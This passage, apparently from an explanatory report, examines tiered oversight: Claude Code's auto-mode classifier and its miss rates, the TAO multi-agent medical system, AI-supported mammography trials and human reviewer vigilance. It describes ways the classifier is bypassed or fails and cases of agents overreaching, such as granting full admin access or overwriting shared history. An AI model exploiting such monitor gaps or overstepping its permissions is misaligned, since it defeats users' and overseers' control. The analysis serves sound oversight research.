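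An organization can measure how often its checkers miss the same errors by giving every checker the same set of known errors and counting those that all of them miss. The test should include human reviewers too. When Anthropic showed dangerous commands to 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed.

Checkers of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same errors. For example, a fixed rule that no agent may delete a database without a backup will hold even if every language model approves the deletion.

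### How auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a language model. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an agent's action can meet three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Reading and searching files changes nothing, so these actions run at once. Users can also write rules that always allow particular commands.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without a check, because version-control software records each change and the user can inspect it later.
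3. **The classifier.** A language model examines everything else before it runs, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Users' own rules could let most actions skip the classifier. Someone tired of approving commands might allow the agent to run any Python program, and the agent could do almost anything through one. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code-formatting tool. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, often a very broad one.

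The agent could otherwise edit files inside the project freely, but by November 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, that it could not change there without a further check.

The classifier can't catch actions that skip it, as ordinary project edits do. If a fifth of dangerous actions were such edits and the classifier caught 83% of the rest, the system would stop about 66% of all dangerous actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, far harder than everyday use. It missed most of the overreaching actions, partly because many were project edits that skipped the classifier.

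The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It found that the classifier got worse at spotting overreach when the explanations and the results of earlier actions were put back. Removing the explanations eliminates one way for the agent's mistakes to mislead the classifier, but models with similar training can still miss the same problems. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models users could choose for the agent.

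An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its task as if from a user, so everything in the task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's request.

### A fast filter and a slower second look

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model considers the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides. Both stages must flag an action for auto mode to block it. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

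| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms that reach it, but also about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the filter caught.

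Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage removes about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worth having if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times the harm of a false alarm. Turan's penalties count the worst miss as 50 times as bad as a needless question, which is well below that limit. The second stage might not be worth having for an agent that could delete the $1,000,000 database. If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the limit rises to about 78,000 times.

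The 17% miss rate is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Auto mode checks authorisation separately from danger, but people give permission in loose language. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

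Users can reduce the ambiguity. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who permits a destructive action has to name what makes it dangerous, such as the branch (line of development) whose history the agent may overwrite. The permission normally covers one action. Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to publish its changes, but Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

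Evidence from ordinary use favours auto mode but is hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

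### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to grant full administrative control of the account. A false alarm typically leads to one retry, so the system can tolerate some without interrupting the user.

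After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system falls back to manual approval until the user approves the action in question. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row being blocked would be one in 16 million, but they are not independent, because an agent that has just been blocked tends to try something similar. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

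Auto mode differs from the running example, where every decision above the threshold goes to a person. It brings in the user mainly when the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly, and the severity of an action matters much less. An agent might try to delete a live database, be blocked, and finish the task another way before anyone looks. The user can find the attempt afterwards in a list of recent blocks. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. If the classifier wrongly allows the database deletion, there is no later tier to stop it.

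A few actions do go to a person because of their type. Users can write rules that require their approval for particular commands. Claude Code also recognises many commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, and by November it handled these separately from the classifier. In a terminal, if the user doesn't respond to the request within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and lets the agent carry on, so an unattended session can continue without losing the folder. Claude Code also denies an action when a check fails to return a verdict.

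In a fully unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks. By November, according to the documentation, the agent kept working without the blocked action. Each block still prevents a particular action, but repeated blocks no longer stop an agent that keeps trying to do the wrong thing.

### From preview to default

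Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose compilers checked it against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Unattended runs and the configuration for American health-privacy law still started with manual approval.

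Anthropic continued to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It had said in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such changes. The rules that force an approval request are a practical way to follow this advice, because they require a person to approve certain types of command regardless of the classifier's decision. But someone has to write those rules in advance, and making auto mode the default brings in many users who have never thought about which commands the rules should cover.

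### Tiered Agentic Oversight in healthcare

Hospitals pass difficult cases from nurses to physicians to specialists. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system (TAO) that imitates this with language models. One model reads the case and lists the kinds of expertise the case needs. Another assigns an agent for each kind to one of up to three tiers. Each agent is a language model instructed to act as, say, a pharmacist or a cardiologist.

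Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that assessment, its reasons, and whether it recommends escalation. The case can move up if any agent in the tier recommends it or if the tier agrees on it as a group. Agents in the next tier may refuse the case and return it with comments. At the end, a separate agent reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

TAO therefore uses both rules from the start of this section. Any one agent in a tier can raise a case, but the agents in the tier above must also agree to take it. They accepted 85.0% of escalations to the middle tier and 70.1% of those to the top tier. If dangerous cases were accepted at the same rates, a case that every lower agent wanted to escalate would go from the bottom tier to the top only about 60% of the time. Some refusals are surely right, since the lower tier may be able to settle the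 case after reading the comments, but each refusal gives the system another chance to dismiss a warning.

Kim and colleagues tested TAO on five sets of questions about safety in healthcare. With every agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On medical triage, which means deciding who gets treatment, it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. The triage score measures whether a choice matches a specified ethical priority, such as fairness or avoiding risk, not how patients would fare. The other gains were about a percentage point or less. When run on a cheaper model, TAO cost about six times as much as asking that model once and took about five times as long.

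Adding more agents without tiers helped less. When agents voted on the triage questions, accuracy levelled off at about 63% after three or four agents, as one would expect if they shared blind spots. TAO's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 69% with six, though the researchers reported the best arrangement they found for each number of agents, which inflates the result. Agents built on the same model, such as a "pharmacist" and a "cardiologist" that both run on Gemini, have different instructions but the same training, and the researchers acknowledge that their errors may be correlated.

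Kim and colleagues also removed agents tier by tier. Taking out the bottom tier did the most damage, and putting the strongest models there worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense, because a case that the bottom tier clears may never reach a better checker. It is also consistent with Anthropic's decision to make its fast filter overcautious. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers removed three agents from the bottom tier and only one from the top. The paper also defines the score used in this test as harmfulness, with lower values safer, but treats higher values as safer in its results.

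In a further study, six doctors worked through 20 triage cases and commented on TAO's handling of them. Their feedback raised TAO's correct answers from 8 to 12 and didn't turn any correct answer into a wrong one. The doctors alone averaged about 10 correct answers (51.8%). Twenty cases are too few to estimate the size of the benefit in a hospital. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on how confident they were that TAO had dealt with the safety risks.

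### Confident requests for a human

TAO requested human oversight more often when the last agent to handle a case was highly confident, a result Kim and colleagues call counterintuitive. The pattern makes sense because the agent's confidence is in its risk assessment, not in the safety of the decision. Being 95% sure that a case is critical is a better reason to call a doctor than being 60% sure that a case is trivial. Confidence above about 90% mostly accompanied cases that the agents rated as high or critical risk.

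In one of the paper's examples, a doctor had prescribed the wrong medication and asked for a 50-word text message apologising to the patient. The message is easy to write, and a check based on the model's confidence in its wording would let it through. But the patient was on dialysis and had a pacemaker. The pharmacist agent rated the case as high risk and escalated it, the next tier agreed, and the final assessment called for an immediate investigation of the error.

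A score based on expected loss would produce the same pattern. The agents were also instructed to escalate high-risk cases, so the pattern isn't surprising. Kim and colleagues interpret it as a sign that TAO can recognise subtle risks. It shows that agents tended to request a human when they rated the risk as high, but not that their ratings were right. An agent that confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk wouldn't ask for a human, and this analysis wouldn't reveal the mistake.

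### Who answers for a case that no tier escalated?

When a user approves actions manually, responsibility seems simple to assign, since someone clicked "approve". In auto mode, the user may never have seen the action. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and advises people to use it only where they trust the general direction of a task. That warning is reasonable for someone who chose the mode, but it is a weaker basis for blaming someone whose sessions began in it by default after an on-screen notice. By contrast, users must accept a warning about responsibility for what the agent does before they can turn off almost all checks.

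When an action causes harm, asking which tier let it through and who set that tier's rules helps an organisation decide what to fix. If the user's own rule allowed the command, the user made that choice. If the action was a project edit, Anthropic decided that such edits could skip the classifier. An administrator may have told the classifier to trust the server that the agent sent confidential data to. But this is a poor way to decide who should answer to the person harmed, because a customer who loses data can't know which tier failed, and each party can point to another tier that should have caught the error.

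The organisation that deploys the system has the strongest claim to that role, because it chose to let some decisions take effect without human review and it benefits from the time saved. The service in the running example knows that about 20 wrong decisions a day fall below its threshold. It can name a manager who accepts that number in advance, and set money aside to compensate the people affected.

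The organisation can object that it relied on the vendor's error rates, which is fair if the rates were wrong or the vendor changed the product without saying so. A customer who accepted a 17% miss rate in March was using a classifier built on Sonnet 4.6. By November the default was Sonnet 5 and the list of blocked actions had grown, so the March figure no longer described the product. A vendor that asks customers to accept the remaining risk should tell them how large it is after each such change.

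Mistakes are hardest to excuse in cases that an upper tier sent back, because the record shows that a lower tier had flagged them. A language model can produce reasons for refusing a case, but it can't be held responsible for the decision as a specialist who declines a referral can. A hospital using a system like TAO could therefore have a doctor review every refused escalation. At the acceptance rates above, that would be 15% of the cases sent up from the bottom tier and 30% of those sent up from the middle one.

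## Results from breast cancer screening

Most of the tests described so far used simulated reviewers or people working through prepared questions. Breast cancer screening has better evidence. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either risk-tiered review or the usual checks, then followed them for two years to find cancers the reviewers had missed.

In most European programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), a practice called *double reading*. If they suspect cancer, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests. In doubtful cases, radiologists may hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall her. A recall is a false alarm if the tests find no cancer.

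An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. These cancers are an imperfect record of what the readers missed, because some grow after the mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Unlike the unreviewed errors in the running example, many missed cancers are eventually found, because they cause symptoms and a cancer registry records them.

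### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), enrolled women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of them had standard double reading. For the other half, a commercial AI system, Transpara, scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

Lång and colleagues reported what radiologists found in each band among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

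| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks on the image | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of examinations that went to two radiologists because of their score contained 85% of the cancers found. In the lowest band, the first reader examined about 5,100 women for each cancer found, so a second reading would have been a poor use of time.

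The full results are in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

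| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers than those in the control group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues didn't measure the time saved, but they estimated that, if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, the reduction in readings for the first 80,000 women in the trial would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

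Gommers and colleagues could conclude that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* for interval cancers, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin, but not that it reduced them. They had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group because the AI would save so much work. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

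### Where the extra cancers came from

The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and interval cancers. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had about 65 more cancers in total.

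Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the rest is probably cancers in the standard group that nobody had yet found. If all 65 were undetected cancers, the true sensitivity of standard reading was about 62%, not 73.8%.

Finding those cancers early helps only if they would have caused harm. Finding and treating a cancer that wouldn't have is *overdiagnosis*, a particular worry with in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers in the AI group and 45 in the standard group. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured because about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are likely to become invasive, and none was in the lowest grade of the main type. Most of the other extra cancers were small invasive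 ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

The next screening round should help to settle the question. If the AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in that round. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, said her team planned to study it. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

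### A test of the whole package

MASAI tested AI as an aid to radiologists as well as for triage. Radiologists in the AI group saw every risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the score was an obvious false alarm.

Triage alone probably didn't raise the detection rate. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing the second reader from about 92% of examinations should, if anything, have lowered the detection rate. The marks and scores must have more than made up for any loss. The scores were meant to influence the radiologists, because radiologists may look harder if they know cancer is likely and raise fewer false alarms if they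 know it is unlikely.

The researchers could have separated these effects with a third group, in which the AI chose the number of readers but the readers saw no scores or marks. Lång told AuntMinnie that the team was running the AI on the standard group's mammograms to compare how the two groups of radiologists handled examinations with similar scores. This comparison would partly substitute for a third group.

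The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to overrule the AI with keeping false alarms low. They also suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI during the trial, because the AI's advantage in detection grew from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full one. Growing trust in the AI might have contributed, and Lång and colleagues warn that this trust could turn into over-reliance with time.

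### PRAIM: alerts in everyday use

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported on PRAIM, a larger German study of everyday screening practice, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose when to use AI software from the company Vara. Every examination still had two readers, and it counted as AI-supported if at least one of them submitted the report through Vara's viewer.

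The software had two thresholds. It put a "normal" tag on examinations with a very low risk of cancer, about 57% of the total. The examinations with the highest risk, about 1.5%, activated a *safety net*. The radiologist first read these without help. If they saw nothing suspicious, the software displayed an alert, showed the suspicious area, and prompted them to reconsider.

In the AI group, the safety net was active for 3,959 of 260,739 examinations. In 1,726 of them, the radiologist had already spotted something suspicious, so the software showed alerts only for the other 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. The other reader could have noticed some of these cancers without an alert, so Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating the effect when they say that the cancers would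 otherwise have been missed.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Some of the women may have had cancers that became apparent later, and others might have had unnecessary treatment if the radiologist had accepted the alert. The researchers planned to examine these cases after two to three years.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

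The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choices distorted the comparison. Some of them used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to account for who read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it normal. The result held under several other methods, but it depends on the adjustment being right. Vara is among the authors' listed affiliations.

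### Less time on cases tagged normal

Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent an average of about 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, a difference of 43%. The median was 16 seconds for tagged examinations, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a safety net, and 99 seconds for those with the safety net. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group. The tag may not explain all of the difference, since a plainly healthy mammogram is probably quick to read anyway.

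In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations and 1,659 in the other 105,848, a rate about 120 times as high. This difference supports spending less time on tagged examinations, but the reasoning is partly circular. If radiologists look less carefully at tagged examinations, they find fewer cancers in them, which makes the tag look more accurate than it is.

The control group allows a rough check, because the software tagged those examinations too but displayed its results only in Vara's viewer.

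| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 examinations | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group sent tagged cases to consensus meetings about as often as those in the control group, which suggests that they hadn't stopped looking. But they found 20 cancers, little more than half of the about 36 they would have found at the control group's rate.

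This is weak evidence that radiologists examined tagged cases less carefully. A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the groups weren't randomised. A radiologist who noticed something on a tagged case might also have switched to the usual software before submitting the report, which would have moved that cancer into the control group. Even if faster reading accounted for all 16 missing cancers, that number is small compared with the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted alerts. Reading tagged cases faster looks like a sensible use of time, provided the programme later checks how many interval cancers appear among the women whose cases were tagged.

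### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

If radiologists find so few cancers in examinations tagged normal, a screening programme might stop having them read those examinations. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every examination tagged normal had received a normal result without a radiologist reading it. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

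The researchers calculated these figures by taking the real results and removing the recalls and cancers among the tagged cases. The radiologists had read those cases too, so they worked with a normal mix of healthy and suspicious images. If they saw only the suspicious ones, they might become more alert or recall more women. The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because it counts a missed cancer only if a radiologist found it at the time.

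In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) ran the same version of Transpara as MASAI on 13,896 examinations from 2010 to 2018, which two radiologists had read without AI. If the radiologists had skipped examinations with scores of 1 to 5, they would have read 54% fewer examinations and raised 38.7% fewer false alarms, but missed 1.6% of the cancers they had found.

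The researchers deliberately included a much higher proportion of cancers than a normal programme would see. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming that radiologists find six cancers per 1,000 women. It shows how many examinations a programme would avoid reading for each extra cancer it missed, at each step up in the cut-off.

| Scores left unread | Share of the sample's examinations | Share of the cancers radiologists had found | Examinations avoided per extra cancer missed |
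|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 38.1% | 0.6% | about 10,900 |
| 1–5 | 53.8% | 1.6% | about 3,000 |
| 1–7 | 67.6% | 2.7% | about 2,100 |
| 1–9 | 84.5% | 7.3% | about 640 |

The average miss rate understates the risk of each further step. Leaving scores of 1 to 9 unread would miss about one cancer per 2,100 examinations overall, but one per 640 among those scoring 8 or 9. A programme should therefore judge each step by what it adds, as the review team did when it compared the riskiest 500 cases with the next 500. The estimates in the first three rows are rough because they rest on only 6, 15 and 26 cancers.

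The Norwegian figures also leave out cancers that radiologists could have found with the AI's help. Examinations with scores of 8 and 9 included 43 cancers that radiologists had found and 74 that became interval cancers. In MASAI, where radiologists could see the AI's marks on examinations with these scores, 12% of the cancers found had a score of 8 or 9, compared with 4.5% in Norway. The two programmes differ in other ways, but a cut-off chosen from old records can look safer than it is, because a cancer below the cut-off appears to be no loss if unaided readers had missed it.

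A Spanish study has since tested such a policy prospectively in 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI alone classed low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The strategy cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about seven more women went back for tests for every extra cancer found. Detection and recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but not with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles.

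### Applying the results elsewhere

These results may not hold even in another screening programme. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the AI gave the higher score to the woman with cancer 89% of the time on average. In a new setting, the figure could plausibly be from 73% to 96%, so they recommend testing the AI locally before using it. They support AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as a replacement for radiologists.

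The distribution of scores also differs between populations. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give each score from 1 to 10 to about a tenth of examinations. In MASAI, only 7.2% scored 10, and in the Norwegian sample, 24% of the examinations without cancer scored 1. A programme that copies another's cut-off may therefore get a very different workload.

Reading mammograms is a narrow task, in which the reader looks at a standard set of images and decides whether to recall the woman. AI has helped less with broader judgments. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

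Screening programmes also find out whether most of their decisions were right. Laboratory tests confirm the cancers, and the registry records many of those that readers missed. By contrast, a company may never discover a security flaw that its coding agent introduced, or may be unable to trace it to the action that caused it. Readers may also find a missed cancer at the woman's next screening, whereas some of an agent's actions are irreversible.

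Mammograms change more slowly than the work of AI agents, whose tools and underlying models can change within months. PRAIM's software had ten updates in under two years, including three to the AI models, but the radiologists were still looking for the same disease in the same kind of image. The AI in these studies also scored images of people, whereas an AI that scores another AI's work might share that AI's blind spots.

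Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. They could also find out whether the women they recalled had cancer. By contrast, someone approving a coding agent's commands may have no security training and seldom hears which approvals were mistakes.

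## Whether human reviewers stay attentive

In the running example, reviewing the riskiest 1,000 decisions gains the service $75,000 a day if reviewers catch every error in them, but only $3,000 if they catch a tenth. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people miss things they are able to see, and have found several causes.

### Four ways to miss an error

One cause of inattention is time spent watching. Radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals as their watch went on, and Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps, and had to respond to the double jumps it made 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.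 Most of the decline came early, so even a fairly short shift doesn't avoid it.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

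Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a test set in which half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

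*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with students doing simulated flight tasks. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to events that needed their attention. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events for which it gave no alert, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took it about 65% of the time.

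The first of these failures is more worrying for triage, because the reviewer assumes that nothing is wrong when the AI flags nothing. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give a hypothetical example from mammography. During a busy session, the AI marks nothing on an image, so the radiologist signs the report without looking closely and misses a small tumour.

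Frequent alerts can also make people less responsive, especially when most are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people's main task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. The number of alerts seems to matter too. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. The study observed ordinary practice, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop.

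Someone approving a coding agent's sixtieth command of the day may suffer from all four effects. The session has been long, dangerous commands are rare, the agent is usually right, and the previous 59 requests were probably harmless. Researchers who only count missed commands can't tell which effect was responsible.

### How triage changes the frequency of errors

Sending only risky cases to reviewers makes errors more common in their queue. In the running example, 1% of all decisions are wrong, but 8% of the riskiest 1,000 are. If reviewers behaved like the people searching for tools, they would miss about 30% of the errors when reviewing every decision and about 17% when reviewing only the riskiest 1,000. The table also shows results for a better AI that makes a tenth as many errors, with the service still reviewing the riskiest 1,000 decisions.

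| | Share of reviewed decisions that are wrong | Errors reviewers catch | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 1% | 70 | 30 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000 | 8% | about 66 | about 34 |
| Same queue, better AI | 0.8% | about 6 | about 4 |

With triage, the service catches about four fewer errors a day and does 9,000 fewer reviews. If rarity made no difference and reviewers missed 30% of errors in either queue, it would catch 14 fewer errors a day with triage. The miss rates come from laboratory volunteers looking at pictures, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect and are not a forecast.

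The better AI is much safer overall, but its reviewers have a harder job. They used to find one error in about 15 cases and now find one in about 180. The service spends $5,000 a day on review, which prevents only about $5,600 in losses. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because the developers will probably have fixed the obvious ones first. An organisation that measured its catch rate with last year's model therefore can't assume that the rate still holds.

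Tests of reviewers often contain errors at a far higher rate than real use would. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant dealt with 18 actions by an AI assistant, seven of which went beyond what the task required. A test like this can compare two designs of a permission screen, but it is likely to overestimate the share of dangerous actions people would catch if only one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

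Triage may also make reviewers less attentive. Even in the queue of risky decisions, 92% of the cases are false alarms, so reviewers may come to expect them. And if reviewers can see the risk score, they may hurry through cases with low scores, as radiologists in the German PRAIM study may have done with examinations tagged normal.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic measured a catch rate before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because the change affected only what the tester saw. The dangerous command was a *seeded error*, a known error placed in the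 review stream to measure the catch rate.

143 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same.

Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept stopping 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 and still approved 874. Most testers were missing dangerous commands before they had much chance to get tired. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command or never read it.

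Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized when the command appeared. If they didn't, the testers who saw it after answering 50 requests may have included more people who habitually click through quickly.

The study has larger weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to support a change to it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code, customers or data at risk. They could correctly assume that nothing would go wrong, and people paid to complete a coding task have little reason to delay it to question a strange command. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful.

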